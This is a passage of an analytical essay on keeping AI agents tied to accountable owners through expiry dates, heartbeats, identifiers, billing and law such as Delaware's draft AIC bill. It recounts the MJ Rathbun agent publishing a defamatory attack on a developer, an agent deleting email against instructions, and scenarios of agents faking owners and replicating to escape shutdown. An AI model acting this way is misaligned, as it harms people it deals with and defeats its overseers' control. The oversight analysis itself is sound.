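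An expiry date stops a forgotten agent even if nobody notices it is still running. *Who Can Say No?* proposes a register that names the person responsible for each agent and includes that person's one-line account of what the agent is for. The agent gets only the access this job requires, and it stops on a set date unless somebody renews it. The written purpose makes renewal easier to judge. If the purpose is "Reconciles accounts in the old ledger", a manager who has never seen the agent has a fair chance of spotting that the company no longer uses that ledger.

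Microsoft has built parts of such a register. An administrator can grant an agent's permissions through an access package, a bundle with an end date. According to Microsoft's *Create Access Packages for Agent Resource Assignments*, the sponsor receives a notice as that date approaches and must extend the access or let it lapse. Permissions that an administrator assigns directly have no end date. In May 2026, Microsoft staff told customers that the periodic checks on whether agents were still needed were manual, but that more automation was coming (Microsoft, 2026). *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a page tracking changes to the product's documentation, now lists two features in preview. One can require sponsors to reconfirm an agent periodically, with enforcement after a grace period. The other notifies the owner of an agent that has been inactive for 60 days, disables its identity after 90 and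 deletes it after 455.

The inactivity rule would work very well for Token Security's unused chatbots, but it would never catch the finance manager's agent, which works every night no matter how long ago people stopped reading its output. Periodic reconfirmation would catch it, because the test is whether a person responds.

| Remedy | Sponsor leaves, agent works nightly | Project ends, agent works nightly | Nobody uses the agent |
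|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to manager | New name on the record, agent continues | No effect | No effect |
| 90-day inactivity rule | No effect | No effect | Disables the agent |
| Five-minute tokens that software renews | No effect | No effect | No standing token, but the agent can request one |
| Expiry that a person must renew | Stops unless somebody renews | Stops unless somebody renews | Stops unless somebody renews |

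Transfer and expiry can also work against each other. If the finance manager leaves and nobody inherits her agent, the renewal notices go to a mailbox nobody reads and the agent stops on its expiry date. If the agent passes to her manager, he or she can renew it without knowing what it does. Transferring it may be right if the company depends on the agent. It would be safer if the new sponsor had to accept the agent explicitly and the old expiry date applied until they did.

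### Renewals that nobody reads

A manager who inherits the reconciliation agent and receives a renewal notice can approve it in a second, whereas refusing might break something at the end of the quarter, and everyone would know who had refused. A busy manager will often approve, a problem much like the "approval fatigue" that Mitchell and colleagues describe in people who oversee agents directly.

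If a departed sponsor's agent passes to a successor, how long it keeps running can depend heavily on how carefully the successor reviews renewals. Suppose the tether's term is 90 days, the sponsor leaves at a random point in it, and the agent is no longer needed. If nobody can renew the agent, it will stop after 45 days on average. If a new sponsor approves half of all renewals without reading them and refuses the rest, the average rises to 135 days. If they approve nine in ten unread, it rises to 855 days, more than two years. These approval rates are only illustrations.

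Sponsors are more likely to approve renewals carelessly when they have many to decide. Simform reports that Agent 365, Microsoft's management product for agents, held nearly 40 million registered agents across tens of thousands of companies two months after launch, or roughly 400 to 2,000 agents per company. A company with 1,000 agents on 90-day terms would have to decide about 4,000 renewals a year, or 16 every working day. Spread across several hundred sponsors, this is little work for each. If it falls to a few managers because departing staff keep leaving agents to them, those managers are likely to approve renewals without thinking about them.

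Microsoft offers an AI assistant that summarises reviews of people's access rights inside Teams, and promotes it as a way to reduce "review fatigue". Microsoft gives no figures for how often reviewers approve access without looking. The assistant might help them notice an agent that no longer has a purpose, or it might only speed up their approvals.

Web certificates, which prove a website's identity to a browser, show another way renewal can lose its meaning. In April 2025, browser makers and certificate companies voted to cut the maximum life of a certificate in stages, from 398 days to 47 by 2029. Few companies will want to renew by hand every 47 days, so most will have software do it. This suits certificates, which mainly need to show that somebody still controls the website, but for agents it would defeat the purpose of renewal, as an automatic heartbeat does. Manual renewal carries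 its own risk, because people can forget to renew something that is still in use. In February 2020, Microsoft Teams went down for several hours because Microsoft had let a certificate expire.

A company could reduce both risks by asking sponsors for fewer renewals but checking each one more carefully. An agent that only reads one folder could run for a long time before renewal. An agent that can change financial records could have a shorter term, and the company could require its sponsor to restate its purpose or name someone who recently used its output. Early warnings to the sponsor and a deputy would prevent most accidental stops.

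The Cloud Security Alliance surveys and Token Security's data are snapshots, so they can't show whether orphaned agents became rarer after a company introduced expiry. A convincing test would set expiry dates for agents in some departments but not others, then count the agents in each that had outlived their purpose and the useful ones that stopped by mistake. Without such a comparison, the argument for expiry rests on how it should work in principle. That argument is strong for an agent with no one left to renew it, but weaker for one that has passed to a busy manager.

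### Agents outside the inventory

A company can put an expiry date only on an agent it knows about. Canale and Soulis (2026) make the same point about deliberately retiring agents in *Detecting Shadow AI*, and cite a vendor's estimate that security teams see roughly a third of their organisation's real AI footprint. "Footprint" is vague, and the vendor benefits from a low figure. But if security teams also saw only a third of their organisation's agents, an expiry system that worked perfectly on those would still miss the other two thirds.

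Canale and Soulis built a free detector for Windows computers that scans once an hour for programs communicating with a language model. In a small test on one workstation, it found all 12 of their artificial agents in most runs. An agent that connected only occasionally appeared in about one scan in three. Repeated scans would probably find that agent within a day, but an agent that runs for one minute a month could go undetected for a long time, and many forgotten agents may well be like this.

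The platforms are extending their inventories to employees' own machines. Microsoft (2026) announced tools to find local agents on Windows devices, starting with the open-source agent OpenClaw and later adding GitHub Copilot CLI and Claude Code. Companies can also block the common ways of running OpenClaw.

Stricter rules could push some agents out of the inventory. Simform notes a warning in Microsoft's guidance that blocking all agent identities may lead teams to use other, less transparent kinds of software identity. A tedious renewal process might do the same. An employee who avoids it to get the month's accounts done probably doesn't mean to create an ownerless agent, but the agent will have no expiry date, and its builder can later forget it.

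The company can address this in the systems its agents use. If the accounting database only accepts software with a registered identity and a current sponsor, an unregistered agent with its own key can't get in. The database is then the verifier, so the check depends much less on the employee's willingness to register the agent. The check works poorly for local agents, however, because they sign in as the employee. Token Security notes that their actions appear in the logs as normal human activity, so the database may be unable to tell the agent from its owner. Disabling the employee's account when she leaves cuts off the agent's access. If she forgets about the agent while she still works there, it can keep using her access until she leaves, which may be years later.

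## A hobbyist's barely watched agent: the MJ Rathbun case

A company can search its directory for agents whose owners have left, but a hobbyist's agent isn't listed in one, and the people it deals with may be unable to find out who runs it. In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on a software developer, and its operator took six days to come forward. The operator was still sending the agent short messages and so hadn't forgotten it, which makes the case harder to classify than that of the finance manager's forgotten reconciliation agent.

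### Six days without a known owner

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. He told the story in four blog posts, beginning with *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), which Longterm Wiki has copied. He wrote there that matplotlib is downloaded about 130 million times a month. Its volunteers were receiving so many poor contributions from AI coding tools that they had begun requiring every submission to involve a human who understood the code.

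MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, a free program that turns a language model into an agent. On Tuesday 10 February it proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib through its account on GitHub, where the project's developers keep their code. Shambaugh closed the proposal under the human-contributor rule. He had also set the task aside for beginners, and had spent longer writing it up than the change itself would have taken him.

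The agent then searched for information about Shambaugh and published a post of about 1,100 words, in which it accused him of prejudice and hypocrisy, speculated that he felt threatened, and included some invented details. It also linked to the post from the matplotlib discussion. Shambaugh later plotted the account's activity and found that it had run day and night for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The agent published the post eight hours into that period, posted an apology on the Wednesday, and kept submitting code to other projects.

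Shambaugh asked the owner to get in touch, anonymously if they preferred. The technology news site The Register wrote to the Gmail address linked to the account and had received no reply when it published *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026). On 12 February the software developer Simon Willison wrote in a post about the case (2026) that it wasn't clear whether the owner was paying any attention. About a quarter of the comments that Shambaugh saw took the agent's side.

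The news site The Decoder reported in *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* that the operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. The operator described the agent as a social experiment to test whether it could find and fix bugs in scientific software. It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several providers so no one company could see everything it did. The operator had told the agent to schedule its own reminders to check for messages, look for projects and submit code. It also kept a blog so the operator could read about its work instead of receiving messages.

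The operator described their role as "five to ten word replies with min supervision". When the agent told them about a comment on its code, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They said they did not order the attack or read it before the agent published it, and that they told the agent to act more professionally when it reported the bad reception.

Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its activity on GitHub stopped. The operator did not explain why they had kept it running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh suspects they were too interested in the experiment to end it.

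### Who wrote the attack

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator's instruction or approval. He estimates a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human posed as an AI or produced the text by hand in a chat window.

Much of his case for the 75% concerns speed and style. The research and the long posts followed each other too quickly for a person working manually. The posts have many features of AI-written text, whereas the operator's statement is rambling and contains spelling errors. The statement also uses curly apostrophes, while the agent's posts use straight ones. Shambaugh adds that a troll would probably have attacked more than once and not apologised.

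Shambaugh supports the 20% by noting that the operator is anonymous, that nobody can verify their account, and that GitHub's records cover only what the agent did there. The operator could have sent the agent instructions at any time during the 59 hours. The main argument for the 5% is that nothing like this had happened before. He also cites an early study from Tsinghua University, which estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

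The activity log is strong evidence against a human posing as an AI, because a person is unlikely to type for 59 hours, but it is much weaker evidence against a directed attack, because an instruction to retaliate takes only seconds to send. Shambaugh's claim that the attack stayed online after the apology, which he says suggests that no operator was present, also looks doubtful. The Register reported that the post had already gone, and could not tell whether the agent, its creator or GitHub had removed it. Shambaugh's 75% estimate for the hands-off account seems reasonable, but it rests partly on the word of somebody with a motive to play down their involvement. In a March interview for *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* (Weiss, 2026), he more loosely called that account "more probable than not".

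Even if the agent acted alone, somebody or something gave it a combative character. An OpenClaw agent starts each session by reading a plain-text "soul" document, which describes its personality and rules. In MJ Rathbun's document, the agent was described as a "scientific programming God" and instructed not to stand down. A person seems to have written some of the lines and a model others. In the standard version, the agent is invited to revise the document, and the operator didn't know when the line about not standing down had appeared. Shambaugh thinks the operator most likely supplied several lines and the agent added others.

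An operator who ordered the attack would have renewed any permission the tether required. The tests below therefore assume the more likely case (75%), in which the operator left the agent to act on its own.

### Testing each tether against the facts

A heartbeat would almost certainly not have stopped the agent. An automatic signal would have continued for as long as the virtual machine was on, and if the operator had needed to send it in person, a message such as "what code did you fix?" would have been enough. To stop the agent before the attack, the heartbeat would have had to lapse within eight hours of the start of that session. Few hobbyists would accept a tether that strict, because the agent would stop on most nights while they slept.

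Zittrain's step limit might have interrupted MJ Rathbun sooner, because the agent was so busy. But the same five-word message could have revived it.

An expiry date could have helped only if it fell on the right day. Longterm Wiki dates the agent's GitHub account to 31 January. Suppose the clock had started then, and the operator had renewed whenever the agent asked before the attack:

| Term | Expiry dates | Effect |
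|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7 and 14 February | The second falls three days after the attack |
| 14 days | 14 February | Falls three days after the attack |
| 30 days | 2 March | Falls after the agent had stopped |

None of these would have prevented the attack, and the shorter two would have ended the aftermath early only if the operator had declined to renew. The operator would probably have renewed, since by 14 February they knew about the bad reception and were still letting the agent run.

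A better renewal request might have changed that by showing the operator how the soul document differed from the version they last approved. Shambaugh told Weiss that an agent with a different core personality is a different entity. On that view, permission for the original agent shouldn't automatically cover what it has become, and a large enough edit could itself end the permission. This would catch drift in an agent's instructions, but it wouldn't help if the operator had written the combative lines at the start.

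An identifier looks more useful, and GitHub already requires part of one. Under its current terms of service, in effect since April 2026, a bot may not register an account. A human may set up a "machine account" for automated work, but must provide a valid email address and take responsibility for what the account does. A real name is optional for a free account. The agent's account, crabby-rathbun, had a public profile that described its interests in computational physics and chemistry but named no owner. A visitor with a complaint could report the account to GitHub.

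The rules made somebody responsible, but they gave Shambaugh no way to find that person. He told Weiss that he would have had to subpoena GitHub for an email address, then subpoena Google, and might still not have found them. Renée DiResta, a researcher at Georgetown University, opens *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online* with this case. She argues that as agents multiply, people online will eventually have to verify that an accountable person is somewhere in the chain. AI Frontiers argues similarly for registered agent IDs, because people harmed by an untraceable agent have no recourse.

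If GitHub had verified the operator and agreed to pass on complaints, Shambaugh would have had someone to contact on the first day. That might not have been enough, because the agent had already told the operator about the trouble and received a one-line reply. But a complaint through GitHub would have been harder to ignore, particularly if GitHub suspended the accounts of owners who didn't answer. That rule would turn an identifier into a tether, with a deadline that starts when somebody complains. It could have shortened the six days, but the first complaint would still have come after the attack.

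The identifier would not have needed to be public. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location but kept them to himself because he didn't want a witch hunt. A licence plate like the one Zittrain proposed would protect an operator from angry strangers but let a court find them.

Requiring the agent to get a person's approval before publishing anything about a named person is the measure most likely to have prevented the attack. *Agent Authenticator* includes a procedure of this kind for actions on a special list. In this case, however, the operator had told the agent not to ask.

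### Between neglect and intent

MJ Rathbun had an operator who directed it loosely, checked on it, and could switch it off. But the agent looked ownerless to everyone it dealt with, and the AI Incident Database's entry on the case, *Incident 1373*, lists its deployer as unknown.

Whether this operator would have accepted a tether at the start depends on the tether, so the case can't be sorted simply as willing or unwilling. They would probably have accepted an expiry date, since they kept the agent in an isolated machine and made no known attempt to prevent anyone from stopping it. They would probably have refused to give their name, since they still haven't given it. They had in effect already refused to approve the agent's actions one by one.

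It's therefore more accurate to ask whether a given operator would accept a given tether than to divide operators into the forgetful and the defiant. Many fall between the two because they want their agents to keep running unsupervised. An agent that works only when its owner is watching is of little use to somebody who wants code written overnight.

This narrows the claim that tethers prevent neglect. The operator was neglectful in the ordinary sense, but an expiry date or a heartbeat would probably have left the agent running, because either would have stopped it only if the operator had become too inattentive to respond.

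Shambaugh sees "a distinction with little difference" between a few bad actors running many agents and poorly supervised agents that rewrite their own goals. That is largely right for the person under attack, because the post is equally damaging either way. The distinction matters more to somebody designing a tether, because a bad actor will just press "renew", while the owner of a poorly supervised agent may respond to a well-timed question.

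### Careless operators and default settings

One objection to relying on tethers for hobbyists' agents is that the operators who most need them are the least likely to install them. An operator who doesn't read an agent's posts before they go out is unlikely to spend an evening setting up signed credentials, and a careful operator who does set them up probably needed them less.

A default tether requires no care from the operator. If the agent software or the company hosting it turns the tether on from the start, careless operators will have one because they never got round to removing it. MJ Rathbun's soul document is a small piece of evidence that defaults survive. Somebody had rewritten much of it, but it still ended with OpenClaw's standard line inviting the agent to update the file as it learned who it was. The operator had left that line in place, and it may have let the agent's character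 drift.

OpenClaw's present defaults do more to keep an agent running than to stop it. OpenClaw's documentation explains in *Heartbeat* that the software wakes the agent at regular intervals, usually every 30 minutes, so that the model can raise anything that needs attention. This heartbeat has a different purpose from the one in a tether, and the agent keeps waking on schedule even if the owner never replies.

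The documentation from May 2026 gave "none" as the default destination for messages from these checks, so an agent on the standard settings could wake 48 times a day and report to nobody. A version that appears to be later sends them to the owner's direct messages, which is an improvement for owners who read them. OpenClaw also saves scheduled jobs to disk so that a restart doesn't lose them, according to *Cron jobs*, part of the documentation in a February 2026 release. Most users want this for a morning reminder, but it also means that a power cut won't end a forgotten job.

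None of these defaults stops an agent because its owner has gone quiet. Such a default looks fairly easy to add, since OpenClaw already has a channel to the owner. It could pause all scheduled work after two weeks without a message from the owner and resume when they sent one, so a mistaken pause would do most hobbyists little harm. This rule would pause an agent whose owner had lost interest in it, but not MJ Rathbun, whose owner sent messages well within that limit.

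An operator can switch a default off. Shambaugh told Weiss that because OpenClaw is open source and can run on open models, no central actor can impose guardrails on somebody determined to misuse it. That is a good argument about bad actors, but it is weaker for careless operators, who mostly don't rewrite the software they download.

A careless operator is more likely to defeat the default by delegating renewals to the agent. MJ Rathbun's operator told the agent to set up reminders for almost everything and to manage them itself. An operator like that would hand over the renewals too if the agent could perform them. The default would therefore need a renewal that only a person can give, as in *Agent Authenticator*, and a service outside the agent's machine to check it.

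The company that rents out the machine could be that service. It could ask a person to confirm each month that they still want an agent running, and suspend the machine if nobody answered. But a hosting company often doesn't know what its customers run, and a monthly check on every rented server would shut down ordinary websites whose owners had missed an email. The check makes more sense on servers sold specifically for agents. GitHub could also fill this role here, because the agent's code, comments and blog all went through it, though that falls under access rules for websites.

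Many OpenClaw agents don't run on rented machines. Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, had one running on a Mac mini. The agent began deleting her email in bulk after she had told it to confirm before acting. *How AI Assistants Are Moving the Security Goalposts* quotes an account in which Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. She was paying full attention but had no quick way to withdraw the agent's permission. A default tether for home machines would need to let owners revoke permission from a phone, as well as limit how long an owner can be silent.

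It's hard to say how many agents such a default would affect. Censys, a company that scans the internet for connected devices, counted 21,639 exposed OpenClaw installations on 31 January 2026, the day MJ Rathbun's GitHub account appeared. An exposed installation is one that strangers can reach over the internet, whether or not its owner is watching. The count may therefore include badly configured agents whose owners talk to them every hour, and it may miss forgotten agents behind home routers. It shows that OpenClaw had spread widely enough for its default settings to matter, but a scan from outside can't detect when an owner last sent a message.

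## When the operator dies or goes out of business

MJ Rathbun's operator could still answer a message, and the finance manager's company could have disabled her agent after she left. A dead operator can't respond, and a company that has closed may have no staff left who know which agents it was running. In these cases, the agent usually stops because a bill goes unpaid.

### Billing as a tether

Billing meets both conditions for a tether, though nobody designed it as a safeguard against ownerless agents. The seller sets it up at the start, so the operator doesn't have to remember to, and the seller checks for payment from outside the agent. When a card stops working, the model provider refuses further calls and the hosting company suspends the server, usually after some reminders. Neither company has to know that the customer has died. The executor can stop the agent without knowing it exists,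 by closing the bank account.

Suppose a man who runs an agent on a hosted server dies on 3 March, and the hosting company charges his card on the first of each month. If his family tells the bank within two weeks, the payment on 1 April fails. The host sends reminders for two weeks and then suspends the server, so the agent runs for about six weeks after his death.

If nobody tells the bank that the owner has died, an agent can run for much longer. In March 2014 a contractor found a woman's body in the garage of her house in Pontiac, Michigan. She had probably died in about 2009, and her bank account had kept paying her bills automatically until the roughly $54,000 in it ran out. An agent charged to that account could have run for years with no owner.

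Billing shows only that somebody is paying, so it can fail as a tether even when the operator's death is known. The operator may have prepaid, as in Zittrain's example of ten years of computing bought in advance. Sellers can limit this by making credit expire. OpenAI and Anthropic have both sold prepaid credits that last a year, which caps how long a dead customer's balance can pay for a model.

Free services can't use unpaid bills to tell that a customer has gone, so they need some other sign. GitHub runs scheduled jobs for free for public projects, but disables the schedule after 60 days without activity in the project. This would stop many forgotten jobs, but like Microsoft's inactivity rule, it could miss an agent that works every night and saves its results to the same project.

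Somebody else may also keep paying without knowing what for. A widow keeps the joint credit card, or a company buys a failed rival and takes over its cloud account. An agent on a small computer in a cupboard, particularly one whose model runs on the same machine, may need only the household's electricity and internet connection, which the family will keep paying for.

### What happened when two companies closed

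In February 2025 the start-up Humane sold much of its technology to HP for $116 million and discontinued the AI Pin, a wearable assistant that had gone on sale at $699 plus a monthly subscription. Ten days after the announcement, the pins lost their connection to Humane's servers. They could still report their battery level, but could no longer answer questions, make calls or send messages.

Embodied, which made a robot companion for children, Moxie, announced in December 2024 that it was closing because a funding round had fallen through. Moxie relied on a language model in the cloud, so the company warned parents that the robots would stop working. It later released software that let families run the server side on a computer at home, using their own account with a model provider. Families who did this replaced Embodied as the operator and paid the running costs themselves.

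Both products depended on servers that their makers paid for, so neither could outlast its maker without help. But they are imperfect evidence about agents, because a pin or a robot mostly responds to somebody who is present. Their customers also noticed at once and complained to the press. An agent that a failed company had been running for its own purposes, such as adjusting prices or answering suppliers, would have no such customers, so these cases could be common but unreported. Whoever winds up the company has a good reason to cancel its cloud contracts, but also a reason to keep an agent running if it brings in money while the business is for sale.

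### Bankruptcy without death

Cancelling a card has no effect on an agent that pays its own expenses. Hu and Fangting consider such agents on a blockchain, a shared record that thousands of independent computers keep synchronized. Each agent holds digital money in a wallet and spends its earnings on the model, computing and storage it needs.

When a customer stops paying for an ordinary server, the host eventually wipes the disk. On a blockchain such as Ethereum, each new transaction costs a fee, but nobody deletes a program when its wallet is empty. An agent that runs out of money stops with its records intact, and anyone who sends it money can restart it, even decades later, which is why Hu and Fangting write that it can only go bankrupt.

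This is more convincing for the wallet than for the whole agent. The language model usually runs on hardware outside the blockchain, and somebody has to keep both the hardware and a suitable model available. An agent revived after thirty years might have money but no model to run on. While the services last, though, the owner's death changes nothing that the blockchain records, because the blockchain cannot distinguish a dead owner from an inactive one.

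### The Agent Inheritance Protocol

Hu and Fangting responded with a fictional draft Ethereum standard, which they dated 20 February 2035 and published on a copy of the official registry's website. The standard requires every agent on the blockchain to have a human owner and a designated heir. They then tried to defeat their own rule, playing both the designers and the attackers in dialogue with language models. The work is a thought experiment about how people and agents might exploit such a rule, and it includes no estimate of how many agents outlive their owners.

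It has six stages:

1. **The agent earns.** An owner sets an agent to work, and it pays its own costs and sends the owner the surplus. Owning the agent means holding its private key and nothing more.
2. **The owner dies.** The agent continues to trade. The family has a death certificate, a will and a court order, but nobody to serve them on.
3. **The standard requires an heir.** Once the system has proof of death, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If the heir doesn't, verified humans vote on a new steward, and if too few of them vote, the agent passes to a commons, much as an estate with no heirs passes to the state.
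4. **Attackers target the proof of death.** Somebody forges a death and takes a living person's agents. Somebody else suppresses the news of a real death and keeps collecting the income. Worst of all, a valuable agent that changes hands automatically gives the next owner a motive for murder.
5. **The designers harden the checks.** Several independent witnesses must confirm each death and stand to lose money if they lie. Transfers are slow, so that a person wrongly declared dead can object. Checks that owners and heirs are human also become stricter.
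6. **The agent supplies its own owner.** It acquires a false human identity with the help of people it pays, and names that identity as its heir. The register shows a verified owner with everything in order. "We have been unable to arrange a meeting with the owner," reports a character in the story.

The stricter checks in stage five make stage six more attractive, because a verified human identity then entitles its holder to more. Hu and Fangting conclude that the contest between designers and agents is never settled. Designers can always add another check, and an agent that passes it can inherit ownership of itself.

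Stage six needs an agent that tries to persist, has money and can deceive a registrar, and the story doesn't show that any agent has done all this. A person who wants an agent to have no accountable owner could get the same register entry by paying somebody to lend their name. Company registers already have this problem. In 2018, the campaign group Global Witness found about 4,000 people listed as under two years old in Britain's register of company owners. Many of those entries may have been typing errors, but the register accepted them all.

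An agent can comply with a rule that it must have an owner even when nobody is overseeing it. The registered owner may have died, may never have existed, or may have taken a fee to be listed without knowing what the agent does. A register helps only if somebody regularly checks that the people named in it still respond.

Hu and Fangting consider terminating a dead owner's agent, setting it free or passing it on. They reject termination because the infrastructure has no off switch. Halting one contract, The DAO, in 2016 took a contested change to the whole Ethereum network. But an owner could write an expiry into the agent's wallet before launching the agent. A program on Ethereum can block payments after a stored date unless the owner has renewed. The program would be hard to alter later, which would help keep the tether in place.

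This kind of expiry needs no proof of death and transfers nothing, so nobody gains an agent by forging a death certificate. Under the fictional standard, by contrast, the agent keeps trading while its ownership is settled. However, an agent free to move its money to a second wallet could avoid the expiry, which applies only to the first. Hu and Fangting admit that their standard binds only agents whose makers adopt it, and the same is true of an expiry.

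### The comparison with abandoned animals

Hu and Fangting compare their fictional standard to a law against abandoning animals. Owners are responsible for the harm their domesticated animals do, while a wild animal belongs to nobody until somebody captures it. Laws against abandonment are meant to keep owned animals from becoming ownerless, and the standard would keep a named human attached to each agent. They call an agent that has lost its owner "feral". The word fits an agent that still works well, since feral animals' capability is what makes them damaging. Free-ranging cats, by one estimate they cite, kill between 1.3 and 4 billion birds a year in the United States.

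The comparison with dogs works better for people who abandon an agent than for people who die. Courts can fine people who abandon dogs, which may deter others, but fines can't prevent owners from dying. When an owner dies, the dog usually passes to the family with the rest of the estate. A neighbour or relative soon notices the dog because it barks and needs feeding, whereas an agent with money in its wallet may give the family no sign that it exists.

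As a last resort, a state can trap or kill feral pigs, but nobody can remove an agent's program from the blockchain. Hu and Fangting therefore expect control to move to services at the blockchain's edges, which can refuse to deal with the agent or freeze its funds.

### Delaware's AI-run companies

A draft Delaware bill would put an ownership requirement into law. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), dated 2 June, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), whose manager is an AI agent. At first, AICs could exist only in a supervised trial. Quinn (2026) reported in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* on 19 November that nobody had yet introduced the bill, and Spotlight Delaware (2026) expects it to be introduced in 2027.

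Each AIC would have exactly one legal owner, called its member, and during the trial that member could not be a human being. Under the trial rules, only an entity organised under Delaware law may apply, the applicant must become the member, and the definition of "entity" excludes individuals. The general part of the draft does allow an individual to be the member. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, describe the member as "a person or an entity", and Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, likewise writes that it may be human or corporate.

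Humans would be involved indirectly. The member names an individual as its contact with the state, and a "member representative" who can act for it. The AIC must also have a registered agent, a person or firm that accepts legal papers on its behalf. The registered agent must have an office in the state where an individual is generally present during working hours. None of these people has an express duty to watch what the AI agent does. The draft defines an AI agent as software that acts "without routine human supervision or intervention".

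What happens when somebody leaves depends on who it is:

| Who is gone | What the draft provides |
|---|---|
| The AI agent | The member runs the company and must appoint another agent within 30 days |
| The member, through dissolution or bankruptcy | Membership ends, and an AIC with no member dissolves |
| The member representative | The registered agent must receive any new contact details within five days |
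| The human who owns the member | No specific rule |

The second row is a legal tether. If the owner disappears, the company's authority to carry on ordinary business ends by default, and its operating agreement can't change this. The draft would treat an individual member's death the same way if Delaware later opened AICs to individuals.

But a company's legal dissolution doesn't switch off its software. The last member's legal representative "may" wind up the company but has no stated duty to, and the company may keep trading for a reasonable time to preserve the value of its assets. A court can appoint a receiver, but somebody has to tell the court first. Meanwhile, the AI agent could keep signing contracts with customers who don't know the company has dissolved.

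The last row of the table shows the more serious gap. Suppose a woman sets up a limited liability company, or LLC, which becomes the member of an AIC, and then she dies. The LLC may survive her, at least for a time, and as long as it does, the AIC still has a member and the rule on missing members doesn't apply. The draft rules out the simplest chain of companies with no human in it by preventing one AIC from owning another, but an ordinary LLC that nobody is running could still own one. In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2021) credits the law professor Shawn Bayern with showing in 2014 that anyone can put an algorithm in control of an LLC.

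The trial's other rules would cover many such cases. A committee vets every applicant, and each applicant must swear that it is technically able to terminate its agent. Each test must finish within 24 months, and before dealing with anyone, the AIC must disclose the expected end date and where to complain. An end date that customers can check is probably the draft's best protection against an absent owner, but an agent could still go unattended for nearly two years. Periodic reports to the state could shorten that period if the committee required them often and a human had to write them. The draft lets an agent sign official filings for the member but doesn't expressly require that agent to be human.

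The draft is stricter about whether the member funds the AIC than about whether the member pays attention to it. The member must keep the AIC adequately funded, and creditors can enforce that duty even after the member has dissolved. In return, the member is generally not liable for the AIC's debts. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the principal drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that this protection is the incentive to take part. Jenkins (2026), a commentator on corporate law, asks why anyone would want to protect owners from liability for what such agents do. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez answer that the activity will otherwise move offshore, and that a legal entity gives courts a defined target. Having that target would help an unpaid supplier more than it would help someone who needs the AI agent stopped immediately and can reach only a registered agent, whose job is to forward letters.

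The protections against neglect therefore depend heavily on state officials, and outsiders would have trouble checking their work. Quinn notes that many of the records companies submit would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law. Stan points out that Patibanda-Sanchez and Nay both promote the programme, which she would help run as Secretary of State and his company is building. James Comer, chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, requested documents about the plan on 26 October, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

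Under the draft, every AIC owes the state a tax of 1,000 dollars a year, and the state must cancel an AIC that hasn't paid for three years. That is too long to have an effect during a 24-month test, but the rule could remove abandoned companies if Delaware made the form permanent. It would remove only those that had run out of money or stopped paying, because an AI agent with access to the company's account could pay the tax every June.

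## Agents released on purpose to run without an owner

Unlike an owner who dies or a company that fails, some people want to leave agents running alone, and a tether would defeat their purpose. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, reported in Hyperdimensional in 2026 that he had met people, some of them well funded, who said they intend to release swarms of agents that nobody controls. Ball gives no names or numbers, and these people may never carry out their plans. But the agents they describe closely match the self-sovereign agents that Qu and colleagues define, and several projects have already tried to build simpler versions.

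### What makes an agent self-sovereign

Qu and colleagues give a self-sovereign agent four properties:

- **Operational independence:** it works without a person watching in real time.
- **Resource autonomy:** it obtains and spends enough money or computing to keep going without a fixed human sponsor.
- **Persistence:** it can move or copy itself between computers, so that no single party can easily shut it down.
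- **Adaptive capability:** it changes its behaviour, strategies or tools when conditions change.

They expect agents to acquire these properties in stages, and describe four levels:

| Level | What the agent can do | Who can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with a sponsor's money and accounts | The sponsor |
| 2. Self-funded | Hold money and earn enough to cover its costs | The company that hosts it, however much money it has |
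| 3. Replicating | Start new copies elsewhere without human help | Anyone who can remove copies faster than new ones start |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Test and install changes to its own strategies and code | No single organisation |

In April 2026, Qu and colleagues wrote that no fully self-sovereign agent existed yet, though the separate technologies it would need were already in use. Ball thinks the best current models may already have the necessary abilities.

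A self-sovereign agent can still have an owner, who sets its goal and collects its profits. The prepaid bot in Zittrain's example has no owner but is not self-sovereign, because it would run only until its money was gone. Deliberately releasing an agent to run without an owner therefore requires only some money in advance, but how long the agent lasts depends on whether it can support itself.

### Earning enough to keep running

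An agent has to break even to reach level 2. Qu and colleagues write this as E[*R*] ≥ *C*, where E[*R*] is the agent's expected revenue over some period and *C* is everything it spends in that period, including on failed attempts.

MiniMax reports that its model costs about one dollar an hour to run in certain configurations. At that rate, an agent that runs day and night needs $168 a week. Qu and colleagues cite one builder's report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or about ten cents a post. At MiniMax's rate, that agent would have made a profit of about $32. Another five dollars a day for servers, tools and fees would have turned the profit into a small loss.

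Freelance work pays more, if the agent can do it properly. Qu and colleagues cite agents that succeeded about 2.5% of the time on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark built from real freelance projects. That 2025 score is too old to describe today's much more capable agents, but even 2.5% could in theory cover the agent's costs. If each project pays $600 and takes the agent ten hours, one success in 40 brings in an average of $15 per attempt, against a cost of $10. But 39 out of 40 clients would receive work they couldn't use, and the agent would soon have no clients.

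Finding customers may be the harder problem. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) describes more than a dozen emails that agents sent to the news site Futurism within six weeks, asking for work or money. A company called iLands runs these agents, and at least some of them have a budget that shrinks with every action they take. One of them, Yun, wrote that it had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20 and that its listing had attracted no orders in 26 days. An agent that cost a dollar an hour to run would have spent $624 in that time. However, journalists mostly hear from failing agents, since one with steady customers has no reason to write to Futurism.

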